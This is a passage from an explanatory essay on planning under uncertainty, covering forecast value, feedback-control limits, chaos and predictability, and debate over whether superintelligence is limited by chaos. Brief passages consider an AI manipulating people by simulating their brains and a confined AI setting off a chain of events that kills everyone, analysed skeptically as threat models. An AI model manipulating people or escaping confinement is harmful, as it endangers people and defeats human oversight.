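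where *X*ₙ is the choice it inherits and *X*ₙ₊₁ the one it makes. The first term is the loss from a badly adapted choice. The second is the cost of changing course, and α sets how high that cost is. Because the cost is quadratic, one change of 10 costs ten times as much as ten changes of 1, so early warning saves money. Millner and Heyen give the example of a firm that can meet a small rise in demand with overtime but needs new staff, machines and suppliers to meet a large one.

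At the end of each period, the planner receives a new forecast of θ for every future period. Each forecast equals the true value plus a random error with variance 1/τₘ, where *m* is the lead time in periods, so a higher τₘ means a more accurate forecast. In the hurricane example, the director's Sunday forecast for Friday has accuracy τ₅, her Monday forecast for Friday has accuracy τ₄, and so on. The errors are independent, so she can combine the forecasts. A discount factor β gives later losses less weight.

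The best rule is a weighted average of the current choice and the conditions the planner expects in each period. If α is 3 and β is 0.95, the current choice gets 58 per cent of the weight, the conditions expected now get 19 per cent, and those expected next period get about 11 per cent. The weight falls by almost half with each further period, so conditions ten periods ahead get less than 0.1 per cent. Uncertainty adds to the planner's losses but does not change the weights, and the planner still does best by acting on its best guesses, as in certainty equivalence.

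Adjustment is already expensive at an α of 3. Millner and Heyen calculated that a planner with this α would follow less than 10 per cent of the variation in the best choice, even if it knew all future conditions. With an α of 1.5, it would follow less than 20 per cent.

In a comparison of lead times, the planner divided an imaginary budget of forecast accuracy among them. With β at 0.95 and prior knowledge roughly as precise as the forecasts, it put most of the budget into forecasts one to four periods ahead, even when the distant future was much more uncertain than the near future. A higher α moved some of the budget to longer lead times, but even at very high values the planner put very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead.

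As the distant future gets closer, a planner with good short-range forecasts will find out most of what a long-range forecast would have provided, usually in time to adjust. A calculation that values a small improvement at each lead time separately leaves this out. It can make long-range forecasts look most worth improving, because the distant future is the most uncertain. Millner and Heyen found that long-range forecasts regain much of their value only when all the forecasts are very weak compared with what the planner already knows, which they consider unrealistic.

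Their formula for the value of forecasts also gives a rough estimate of the remaining penalty. Suppose all future periods are equally uncertain, with α at 3 and β at 0.95. A planner that foresees conditions perfectly one period ahead, and not at all beyond that, avoids about 70 per cent of the penalty it would have without forecasts. One that sees four periods ahead avoids more than 99 per cent. If α is 20, which discourages adjustment so strongly that the planner hardly moves, the figures are about 40 and 87 per cent.

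The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) reports that three-day forecasts of a hurricane's track had become more accurate than one-day forecasts were 40 years earlier. The error had fallen most at long lead times, but Millner and Heyen (2017) attributed most of the gain in value for many users to the smaller improvements at short and medium lead times.

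People may want long-range forecasts even when they are worthless. Millner and Heyen retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Statisticians in his unit found that forecasts for the following month were no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. The reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

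The model supports the escape argument for planners who can keep adjusting, but it rests on two assumptions that favour them. The first is that being 10 units too low does as much harm as being 10 units too high, and that a small error does very little. The second is that the planner's choices don't affect the conditions it faces. Millner and Heyen therefore apply their results to individuals, firms and local governments, and less to actors large enough to change their own environment. A town adapting to climate change can treat the climate as given, but the world as a whole can't when it decides how much to emit.

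### Decisions with only one chance

Millner and Heyen make an exception for one-shot decisions with a fixed interval between action and outcome. A farmer chooses a crop at the start of the season and can't replace it two months later if the rains fail. A forecast that arrives after planting has no value for that choice, however accurate it is. The equivalent case in the reserve problem is when nobody sells late units and the penalty stays at 20.

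Some decisions let the planner choose when to commit. Suppose an agency must build a depot in one of two towns before a storm, and each town is equally likely to need it. A depot in the wrong town costs the agency 40. In a month it will know which town is at risk, but waiting costs 5. Building now carries an expected loss of 20, so the agency should wait. If it could move a depot for 8, the expected loss from building now would fall to 4, and it should build at once. When a choice is irreversible, even a planner that never chooses wrongly may lose something because it has to wait.

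The effect is larger in a plan with many steps. If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of working, and one failure ruins the plan, the whole plan has about a 60 per cent chance. If the planner can notice a failure and try each step once more, with the same odds, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. Without second attempts, each step would have to work about 99.8 per cent of the time for the plan to reach 98 per cent. Replanning can therefore replace a lot of foresight, provided that the planner can still try again after a step fails.

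### How much feedback can achieve without a model

So far the planner could at least be sure that a correction would work. If it does not know how the system will respond, each correction is also partly a guess. In control theory the question becomes how much ignorance feedback can make up for, and for one simple system there is an exact answer. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, surveys this work. The system has a single state *y*, which develops as

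*y*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*y*ₜ) + *u*ₜ + *w*ₜ₊₁

The planner sees *y* exactly and can choose an input *u* of any size. It does not know the function *f*, and the disturbance *w* can take any value within some bound. The planner succeeds if it keeps *y* within finite limits forever, which control theorists call stabilising the system.

The number *L* measures the planner's ignorance and limits how steep *f* can be. If two states are a distance *d* apart, the values of *f* there can differ by at most about *Ld*, plus a fixed allowance for small jumps. If *L* is 2, two states 100 apart lead to outcomes at most about 200 apart, before the planner's input.

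Xie and Guo proved in 2000 that a single feedback rule can stabilise every such system if *L* is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. At or above that number, every rule fails on at least one of the systems. This includes rules that use the whole history and any amount of calculation, so a more intelligent planner cannot find a rule that avoids this limit. Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, call the number the Xie-Guo constant.

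A simplified argument that leaves out the disturbance explains where the number comes from.

1. The planner knows what *f* did at every earlier state, because it saw the outcome and can subtract its own input.
2. Suppose the latest state lies outside the range of all the earlier ones, a distance *g* beyond the edge. The nearest state with a known outcome is the one at the edge, so the planner can predict *f* only to within *Lg* either way.
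3. Let *R* be the width of the range, including the latest state. The safest input aims for the middle of it, because the error could go in either direction. At worst the next state lands a distance *Lg* from the middle, which is *Lg* − *R*/2 beyond the edge.
4. If this overshoot is negative, the next state falls inside the range and the escape stops. If it is positive, the range grows by that amount and the planner faces the same problem again.

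In one example, two states are a distance 1 apart, so *g* and *R* are both 1. If *L* is 2, the overshoots are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.375, and the next would be slightly below zero. The planner has caught the system because the range has grown faster than the errors. If *L* is 3, the overshoots are 2.5, 5.75 and 12.6, and they keep growing.

An endless escape requires the range to grow by some factor *x* greater than 1 at every step. Substituting this into the third step gives *x*² − (*L* + ½)*x* + *L* = 0, which has a solution above 1 only if *L* is at least 3/2 + √2. The full proof must also handle the disturbance and states that fall between earlier ones.

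*L* measures only what the planner does not know. A planner with an approximate model can use its input to cancel the part of *f* that the model captures, so the limit applies only to the rest. It can stabilise a system with a slope of 10 if the model leaves an unexplained slope of 2, but not if the model leaves an unexplained slope of 4 that could take any form. In this system, learning must make the error small enough before feedback can correct what remains.

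### Learning the system and still losing control

Knowing the form of the system is not always enough to stabilise it. Guo also considers a planner that knows *f* exactly except for a single multiplier, θ. The function grows like *y* to the power *b*. If *b* is below 4, the planner can stabilise the system by certainty equivalence, updating its estimate of θ as data arrive. If *b* is 4 or more, every rule has some chance of failing, and when it fails the state grows faster than exponentially.

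A rough calculation explains the 4. With disturbances of about size 1, the planner can use an outcome observed from state *y*ₜ₋₁ to estimate θ to within about 1/*y*ₜ₋₁ᵇ. It then uses this estimate to cancel an effect proportional to *y*ₜᵇ, which leaves an error of about (*y*ₜ/*y*ₜ₋₁)ᵇ, and this error is roughly the size of the next state. Suppose bad luck takes the state from 10 to 100. The following states are about 1,000, 1,000 and 1 if *b* is 3, but about 10,000 and 100,000,000 if *b* is 4.

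The planner's estimate of θ keeps improving, but more slowly than the system amplifies the remaining error. Without the disturbance, the planner could learn θ exactly and control the system for any value of *b*.

A planner can also have a perfectly accurate model and still lose control. In another case that Guo describes, the system switches at random between two modes that multiply the state by *A*₁ or *A*₂. The planner knows both numbers and the probability *p* of a switch at each step, but it can't see which mode is active. Du and colleagues' planner, by contrast, always knew the mode. Feedback can keep the average squared state finite only if

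(*A*₁ − *A*₂)² × *p*(1 − *p*) < 1

At best, the planner can work out which mode was active last time. It must still allow for a switch, so it aims at the average of the two modes, weighted by their probabilities. The left side of the formula is the average squared error that remains, as a multiple of the squared state. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ differ by 3 and the chance of a switch is 10 per cent, this multiple is 0.81 and feedback works. If the chance is 20 per cent, the multiple is 1.44 and no rule works. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and replanning removes its effect only when the two modes are similar enough or the planner can predict the switches well enough.

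### Systems with many parts

The limit becomes stricter when several unknown parts affect one another. Li and Shi studied networks in which every node follows the same unknown function and passes its output to other nodes. Their limit is the Xie-Guo constant divided by the largest total strength of the links into any node. If a node receives signals of full strength from three others, the limit is about 0.97 instead of 2.91. This limit applies even to a controller that sees the whole network and chooses every input, provided its rule must work for every network with that strength of connection.

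Li and Shi's nodes share one function of a single variable. Liu's *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, a preprint from August 2026, covers the case where every state variable can affect every other in an unknown way. Liu proves that an exact limit exists for any number of variables. Below it, one feedback rule stabilises every system, even if the planner does not know *L* or the size of the disturbances in advance. At or above it, every rule fails on some system, even without disturbances.

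The limit on *L* never rises as the number of variables grows, and it approaches 1. It lies between 1.4 and 2.91 with two variables, below 1.141 with 100, and below 1.01975 with 1,000. When *L* is less than 1, each step shrinks the distance between states, so the system stays bounded even if the planner does nothing. In a large system of this kind, feedback without a model can therefore add very little to what the system would do by itself.

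The earlier argument suggests why. With one variable, a state can leave the range of states already visited in only two directions, and one of those states lies at each end. With 1,000 variables, there are always new directions, and a state that moves in one of them may be far from every state whose outcome the planner knows.

Knowing the structure can make the problem much easier. If the planner knows that the variables do not affect one another, it can treat the system as 1,000 separate ones, each with a limit of 2.91. Greater intelligence could help a good deal, because a planner that works out which parts are connected depends far less on feedback.

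### Observing often enough

The systems described so far move in steps of fixed length. If a system changes continuously, the planner can do better by checking it more often. Guo describes a system whose state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *u*, where *u* is the planner's input and *f* is unknown. The size of *f*(*x*) is at most *L* times the size of *x*, plus a constant. The planner observes the state at intervals of length *h* and keeps its input fixed in between.

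Whether a stabilising rule exists depends on the product *Lh*. One exists if *Lh* is below log 4, about 1.39. If *Lh* is above 7.53, every rule fails on some system, and the state grows by at least a factor of *Lh*/2 between observations. Guo left the range between the two numbers as an open problem. If *L* is 0.1 per day, a planner that checks every 13 days can keep control, but no rule can guarantee control for one that checks every 76 days.

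Here speed can replace knowledge. A planner that observes and acts ten times as often can handle an *L* ten times as large without knowing any more about *f*, and for any *L*, some interval is short enough. This is probably control theory's best support for the third step of the escape argument, but it holds only if the planner can observe and act as quickly as it thinks.

### Delay when the model is right

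A delay between observing and acting limits feedback even when the planner knows the system perfectly. Balancing a stick on the hand is an example. If the stick is light and has a weight at the top, its lean grows like e^(*pt*) once it starts to fall, where *p* = √(*g*/*L*) and *L* is the stick's length. For a stick 1 metre long, *p* is about 3.1 per second.

Suppose the person balancing the stick reacts after a delay τ and sometimes misjudges its position slightly. Each misjudgment makes the person move their hand wrongly, which moves the stick. If the errors vary at the worst possible frequency, the stick moves at least e^(*p*τ) times the size of the error, whatever rule the person uses. Roughly, this is because no correction can take effect until τ has passed, and a fall grows by a factor of e^(*p*τ) in that time.

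For the 1-metre stick, cutting the delay from 0.3 seconds to 0.03 seconds lowers the bound from about 2.6 to about 1.1. For a 25-centimetre stick, the same change lowers it from about 6.5 to about 1.2, so faster reactions help most when the system is fast. The bound reaches its minimum of 1 only when there is no delay.

A better model would not help here, because the person already knows exactly how the stick falls. They could use a longer stick, which falls more slowly. Planners often have a similar choice between reacting faster and changing the system so that they have more time to react.

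### Delays that faster thinking leaves in place

In most plans, responding to a problem takes time because someone has to notice it, decide what to do, and have the decision carried out. An AI system that thinks much faster than people could shorten the first two steps, but factories, ships and legislatures might still take as long as before.

The benefit of faster decisions depends on how much of the response time is spent deciding. If a disease outbreak doubles every week and the response takes six weeks, the outbreak grows 64-fold before the response takes effect. If officials spend five of those weeks deciding and one delivering medicine, instant decisions would cut that growth to twofold. If they spend one week deciding and five making and delivering the medicine, the outbreak would still grow 32-fold even with instant decisions.

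A capable planner could also speed up the slower parts. It might find a quicker manufacturing process, move supplies closer to where people will need them, or persuade a government to approve emergency measures beforehand. Some of this costs money in advance, so the planner again faces a penalty like the one in the reserve problem. A planner whose suppliers need five weeks must hold enough stock to cover five weeks of growth, or accept the damage.

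Other delays are hard to shorten because people want them. Courts give both sides time to prepare, and governments consult the public before they change the law. A planner could shorten these delays only by getting people to agree or by bypassing them, which may provoke opposition that takes longer to resolve than the original delay.

A planner who buys late at a high price is often paying to shorten a delay. Air freight costs more than sea freight, and a factory pays its staff more to work at night. In the reserve problem, *c* therefore depends on how soon the planner needs the extra units. If no supplier can deliver in time at any price, recourse is impossible and the whole penalty returns.

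### How far the theorems apply to society

The numbers in these theorems do not transfer to economies or governments. Nobody can measure the *L* of an electorate, and a society has no fixed function *f* that maps each state to the next. The proofs show only that for every rule there is some system on which it fails, and that system may be very unusual. A planner facing an ordinary process with the same *L* might do well. It has more reason to worry about the worst case when an opponent chooses the response.

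Growth in society also has limits. An outbreak runs out of people to infect, and a panic ends when everyone has sold. The state therefore stays bounded whatever the planner does, but it may settle somewhere the planner would strongly prefer to avoid. Keeping a system bounded is a weak goal because a planner could achieve it and still have a large penalty.

The theorems assume a planner with some advantages that no real planner has. In Xie and Guo's system, the planner observes the state exactly and can apply an input of any size. A government learns the unemployment rate weeks late and with errors, and it cannot raise spending without limit. If feedback can fail even with perfect measurements and unlimited inputs, a planner without them has no general guarantee that it can correct its mistakes.

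Comparing how fast errors grow with how fast they can be corrected carries over much better than the exact limits do. If people live longer than expected, the government can raise the payroll tax that funds pensions a little each year, because the shortfall builds up over decades. During a bank run, depositors may empty the bank in a day, so a rescue that takes a week to arrange comes too late even if officials predicted every withdrawal.

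## Chaotic systems: what cannot be predicted and what can still be controlled

The argument that the penalty has a minimum begins with chaotic processes, where a planner can know the rules exactly and still be unable to forecast far ahead. A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different later states. A chaotic system magnifies small errors for as long as it runs, whereas a falling stick does so only until it hits the ground.

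### How far ahead a forecast can reach

While an error is small, it grows roughly exponentially. The Lyapunov time, *T*, is the time in which it grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. An initial error δ therefore becomes δ × e^(*t*/*T*) after a time *t*. If the planner can tolerate an error of up to Δ, the forecast remains useful for a time

*H* = *T* × ln(Δ/δ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose *T* is one day and the planner's measurements are a thousand times finer than the error it can tolerate. The forecast lasts 6.9 days. To make it last twice as long, the planner needs measurements a million times finer than that tolerance.

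Heninger (2023) calculates how fast errors grow in a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. The disks have radius *R* and are at least a distance *L* apart. If the ball is off course by a small distance *d*, it hits the disk at a point where the surface faces a different direction than at the intended point, by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this angle, so the ball is off course by at least 2*Ld*/*R* when it reaches the next disk. If *R* is 2 centimetres and *L* is 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

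A camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces before the error is as large as a disk's radius. A camera a million times more precise, which locates the ball to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents further progress, because measuring the ball's position more precisely would make its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

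### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The atmosphere is the most closely studied chaotic system. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang and colleagues ran detailed global models from slightly different starting states. They estimated that useful forecasts of day-to-day weather last about 10 days, and that cutting the initial error tenfold would extend this by up to 5 days. By the formula, that extension corresponds to a Lyapunov time of about 2.2 days. Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace. They guess that exponential growth in computing power has been offsetting an exponential increase in the problem's difficulty.

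Each further tenfold improvement would add another 5 days if the formula held at every scale, but the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the gains shrink, because errors in the atmosphere grow faster in small eddies than in large storms. In a standard model of turbulence, a feature half the size takes about 63 per cent as long to change. If measuring features half as large adds one day to the forecast, the next halving adds only 0.63 days and the one after that 0.40. An endless series of halvings would add 2.7 days in total. Lorenz estimated that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after two to three weeks, however fine the measurements.

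Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, an AI forecasting system that Google DeepMind trained on past weather, and adjusted the starting state of each forecast to make the result match what later happened. This reduced the average error at 10 days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

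Forecasters could not have made these predictions at the time, because the adjustments relied on later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on the fourth day. So part of the adjustment seems to have corrected real errors in the measured state of the atmosphere, but much of it probably did not.

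Such models may also be unable to test the limit. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that Pangu-Weather reproduced the growth of errors as large as those in today's measurements, but missed the very fast growth of much smaller ones. A model with this fault would make it appear that ever better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely, even if this were not true of the atmosphere. The 2025 result is good evidence that forecasters can improve their starting data, but weak evidence against a limit of two or three weeks.

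### Predicting the statistics

A planner that cannot predict what a chaotic system will do on a given day may still know how often each outcome occurs. In a textbook example, a number *x* between 0 and 1 changes at each step to 4*x*(1 − *x*). An error of one part in ten billion doubles at each step on average, so the forecast is useless after about 33 steps. But from almost any starting point, *x* averages 0.5 in the long run and spends about 20 per cent of its time above 0.9. *Keynesian chaos revisited* (2024) reports a similar result for a chaotic model of a national economy, in which future GDP remains predictable on average.

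Such statistics let a planner choose the best safety margin, but the planner still needs one. Suppose the need in the reserve problem is 80 + 40*x* units, the planner must buy long before it can forecast *x*, and late units cost 5 each. The planner should buy in advance until the chance of needing another unit falls to one in five, which happens at about 116 units. It then spends about 118.7 on average, while a planner who knew each need beforehand would spend 100. The first planner spends about 18.7 more even though it knows the rule and the long-run frequencies perfectly.

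Heninger and Johnson point out that statistical predictions can fail too. In some chaotic systems the statistics change unpredictably over time, and in others they depend on how the system started. A planner may then not know even the normal range of outcomes. It might still find a few stable patterns, and a more intelligent planner would probably find more of them than people have.

### The case for a ceiling on intelligence

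Heninger and Johnson argue from limits like these that some skills have a ceiling for any intelligence. They imagine a system with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Its instruments have finite precision, its theories are trustworthy only where someone has tested them, and heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales. The system can reduce some of these errors, but chaos magnifies the rest until more intelligence no longer improves a detailed forecast.

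How much this restricts a planner depends on the Lyapunov time. AI Impacts says that the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be below 100,000 years, so the chaos hardly affects human plans. It gives a typical Lyapunov time of less than a second for chaos that arises from neurons. It concludes that even the most exact copy of a brain that physics allows would diverge from the original within about a second, in whatever respects the brain is chaotic.

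The evidence that chaos in the brain affects behaviour is much weaker than the evidence about chaos in weather. Single neurons, small networks and neurons in sense organs can behave chaotically under some conditions and regularly under others. Recordings of the whole brain's electrical activity are hard to predict, but researchers can seldom tell whether the cause is chaos or noise. Heninger and Johnson say that nobody yet knows how chaos in the brain affects what people do. Two copies of a person could differ in the firing of millions of neurons and still give the same answer when asked their name.

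AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable. Some behaviour may depend on parts of the brain that are not chaotic, and some on averages that stay stable. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because their brains are alike. For predictions more than a second ahead, such rules of thumb might outperform a detailed simulation, just as historical averages outperform weather models beyond the forecast horizon.

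If so, a superintelligent system could not manipulate someone by simulating their brain, trying thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked. It could still use what generally persuades people, or people of a certain kind. The chaos argument does not estimate how well this or other methods would work.

### Do longer horizons reduce the value of intelligence?

Barak and Edelman apply similar reasoning to companies and countries. They argue that a highly skilled forecaster has a large advantage when predicting moderately far ahead. Further ahead, the system becomes unpredictable and the best forecast is a simple rule, which a much less skilled forecaster can also use. They therefore expect AI systems to have a larger advantage as engineers than as chief executives.

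Their evidence comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to young men, which Dal Bó and colleagues matched to the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
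| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman read the table as showing that jobs with longer horizons require less of this kind of ability. If the ability were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

AI Impacts offers another explanation. Leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma, and selecting for those lowers their average cognitive score. By a rough calculation, this effect could be large. Suppose a board chooses the best of 1,000 candidates by adding up their scores on ten independent and equally important traits, one of which is cognitive ability. On average, the winner would be only about one standard deviation above the mean in cognitive ability, close to the figure for the heads of large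 Swedish firms.

The table also gives some support to the opposite view, since the heads of larger firms scored higher. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed to *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, a paper based on the same Swedish data, which found that CEOs' cognitive ability rose modestly with firm size and pay. All the scores come from within the human range, so they are weak evidence about a planner far outside it.

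AI Impacts also argues that finding good simple rules for a chaotic system, and knowing when to apply each one, may be very difficult. But each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit over longer horizons.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the use of chaos theory itself. The theory usually describes systems whose possible states lie within bounds and whose chances of being in each state settle into a fixed distribution, after which the starting state no longer matters. But economic output and technology have grown for centuries without settling, and they are probably still far from any physical limit. If two economies start at the same size and grow at average rates of 4 and 3 per cent a year, the first will be 62 per cent larger after fifty years, even if growth is erratic from year to year. A planner who could raise the growth rate would therefore have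 a long-term advantage that chaos would not erase.

A reply in the same discussion divides the future into a trend, which a simple rule predicts about as well as anything can, and chaotic fluctuations, which are noise in the long run. This answer is reasonable for someone who only forecasts the trend, but it doesn't cover a planner who changes the trend, for example by inventing something.

It is also unclear whether economies are chaotic in the technical sense. The econometricians Mototsugu Shintani and Oliver Linton used output data from several countries to estimate whether small disturbances grow or fade, and found that they fade in most of the series. Such an economy would be hard to forecast because new shocks keep arriving, but a planner who could foresee the shocks would not face an exponentially growing error.

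Barak and Edelman's conclusion also assumes that people can get reliable help from AI systems built for short, checkable tasks. They compare a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. If both firms have equally good short-range forecasts, the AI-run firm can win only through better long-term strategy, and Barak and Edelman think that advantage is small. The argument also assumes that an AI chief executive would gain little from deciding faster.

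### Why unpredictable systems can still be controlled

Critics reply that the argument from chaos would also show that people cannot achieve much. If chaos is common, plans need predictions, and chaotic systems defeat prediction, then humans could not have reached the Moon. They did reach it, so they evidently found enough regularity in the world to plan with. Chaos theory does not show that people have already found most of the useful regularity, and without showing that, it cannot show that a superintelligent planner could do little better.

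Heninger anticipates a version of this objection, which is that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They score most of their points from the parts of the table where the ball is predictable. His critics think this refutes his argument. They accept the 12-bounce limit but say it limits the score only if the player has to let the ball bounce.

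The dispute turns on whether a planner that cannot predict a system can still control it. Suppose a planner wants to keep a chaotic system on a chosen path. At intervals of length *h* it measures how far the system has strayed, with an error of at most δ, and cancels the deviation it has measured. Up to δ of deviation remains and starts growing. Just before the next correction, the deviation is at most

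δ × e^(*h*/*T*)

This bound does not depend on how many corrections the planner has already made. If *T* is a day, the deviation is at most 1.3δ with corrections every six hours, 2.7δ with daily corrections, and 148δ with corrections every five days. New disturbances between corrections would add to these figures, but the total would stay bounded. The rules of pinball forbid nudging the ball between the disks, but someone who could do so after every bounce, and could see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, would keep it within about half a millimetre of its path indefinitely, even though measurements that precise allow a forecast of only three bounces.

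The planner also needs enough force. If *U* is the largest deviation it can cancel in one correction, it can wait at most about *T* × ln(*U*/δ) between corrections. This is the formula for the forecast horizon, with *U* in place of the tolerable error. The forecast has to hold only until the next correction, rather than until the end of the plan.

A planner can therefore substitute speed, forecast quality and force for one another. It can wait 2.3 Lyapunov times longer between corrections if it either measures ten times more finely or pushes ten times as hard. A planner that corrects every seven Lyapunov times needs a *U* about 1,100 times as large as its measurement error. If it corrects ten times as often, it needs a *U* only twice as large as the error.

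A robot from a laboratory at the University of Tokyo wins every game of rock-paper-scissors by reacting quickly, without predicting what its opponent will choose. It watches the opponent's hand with a high-speed camera and forms the winning shape a few milliseconds after the hand begins to reveal the person's choice.

### Steering with small pushes

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that a planner can sometimes exploit chaos. A chaotic system typically contains a great many orbits that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. These orbits are unstable, so the system never stays on one for long, but it eventually comes close to each of them. The planner picks the orbit it prefers, waits until the system comes near, and then makes a tiny adjustment on each cycle to stop it drifting away.

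The planner only needs to forecast the next pass, and can learn from recorded data how the system behaves near the orbit. The pushes can be as small as the noise allows, but with weaker pushes the planner usually has to wait longer for the system to come close enough to the orbit. Later that year, Ditto, Rauseo and Spano used the method to hold a chaotically vibrating metal ribbon in a regular motion.

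Sensitivity can also allow a small action to produce a large change. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used little fuel to redirect a spacecraft to a comet, because small course changes near the Earth and Moon have large effects later. They tracked the spacecraft throughout and could correct its course.

Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay also argued that anyone who knows a chaotic system's state and dynamics well enough can steer it with arbitrarily weak influence. Others replied that this requires continued intervention, because the system stops following the plan once the planner loses contact with it. One commenter suggested that if chaos in the brain forced a manipulator to keep renewing its influence, a nature retreat might be enough to clear someone's mind of that influence.

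### The minimum flow of information

Control theorists have worked out how much information a planner must keep receiving. Suppose it knows the state of a system to within an interval of width *W*. A message of *b* bits can tell it which of 2ᵇ equal parts of the interval contains the state. The system then multiplies the remaining uncertainty by a factor *a*, and new disturbances add *D*, so the next width is

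(*a*/2ᵇ) × *W* + *D*

The width settles at *D*/(1 − *a*/2ᵇ) at most if 2ᵇ is larger than *a*, and grows without limit if 2ᵇ is smaller. The planner therefore needs more than log₂ *a* bits per step to keep the width bounded. In pinball *a* is 5, so the threshold is about 2.3 bits per bounce. With 2 bits, the width grows by at least a quarter at every bounce, while with 3 it settles at about 2.7 times *D* at most.

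This is a simple case of the data-rate theorem, which Nair and Evans proved for noisy linear systems in *Stabilizability of Stochastic Linear Systems with Finite Feedback Data Rates* (2004). The theorem holds for every way of encoding the messages and every rule for acting on them, so a more intelligent planner needs just as many bits. Unlike the planner in Xie and Guo's system, this one already knows the dynamics, but it still needs observations.

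Controlling a system that changes continuously takes at least about 1.44/*T* bits of information per unit of time for each direction in which errors grow, where *T* is the Lyapunov time for that direction. A thousand such directions, each with a Lyapunov time of one second, would need about 1,440 bits per second, far less than a phone call carries. The number of bits will therefore seldom be the obstacle. It is harder to measure every unstable direction, push on it, and respond in time.

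A planner can also change the system so that errors stop growing. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but a 10-centimetre one stays upright without any measurements if a motor shakes its pivot up and down by 5 millimetres either way more than about 45 times a second. AI Impacts accepts that engineers can sometimes remove chaos or make it irrelevant, and that people can partly control the weather by adjusting what they do every day. It expects fewer systems to be truly unpredictable than to be chaotic.

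### What remains of the penalty

During a blind stage, when the planner can't observe the system or can't act on it, errors grow uncorrected, so the planner needs a margin large enough to cover all of that growth.

Suppose the need in the reserve problem varies chaotically between 80 and 120 units, with a Lyapunov time of one week, and the planner cannot buy late. The penalty equals the size of the forecast error, whether the forecast is too high or too low, up to a maximum of 20 units, which is the penalty with no forecast.

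| Weeks between order and use | Penalty if today's error is 1 unit | Penalty if today's error is 0.1 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 14.8 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 |

Measurements that are ten times better remove nine-tenths of the penalty when the planner orders three weeks ahead, but none of it when the planner orders six weeks ahead. The planner with the worse measurements would gain more from shortening the delay from six weeks to one than from any plausible improvement in its instruments.

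AI Impacts describes a story sometimes told about superintelligent AI, in which a system confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and ends with machines that kill everyone. In this story, the system acts once and then cannot see or correct what follows. AI Impacts calls such arguments ridiculous, and the results on controlling chaotic systems do not support them, because those results apply to a system that keeps its access to the world and can adjust a modest plan as it goes.

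The rest of the penalty comes from avoiding chaos. Suppose a ship can take a coastal route that always takes 10 days, or cross open sea in 6 days in good weather and 20 in bad. Good and bad weather are equally likely, and the captain must choose before any forecast is useful. The crossing averages 13 days, so the captain follows the coast. Someone who knew the weather would cross when it was good, follow the coast when it was bad, and average 8 days. The captain's penalty therefore averages 2 days per voyage, although no voyage goes wrong and the loss doesn't appear in the ship's records.

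Expert pinball players make the same trade when they keep to the safe ramp, which Heninger says is rather boring to watch. Some of these ramps release extra balls after repeated use, and he guesses that designers do this to bring the chaos back. A planner may not always be able to stay in the predictable part of its environment, especially if someone else is designing it.

A planner with enough power might instead make its surroundings more predictable. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner would have a reason to do this, and compares it with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. Such simplification can greatly reduce the planner's uncertainty, but it may also make a forest less productive or a city a worse place to live.

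## Opponents who choose their response

Weather and other chaotic processes produce bad outcomes only as often as their own dynamics lead to them, whereas an opponent studies the plan, or guesses at it, and picks the response that the plan handles worst.

In the reserve problem, a planner who buys 110 units has enough in three years out of four. If a saboteur knows how much the planner has bought and can set the need at any level from 80 to 120, the saboteur will set it above 110 every year, and the plan will always fail. Bertsimas and Sim reduce excess caution by removing unlikely scenarios from the uncertainty set, which works only if those scenarios stay unlikely.

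### Matching pennies

The simplest contest of this kind is matching pennies. The planner and an opponent each secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices. The planner wins 1 from the opponent if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ.

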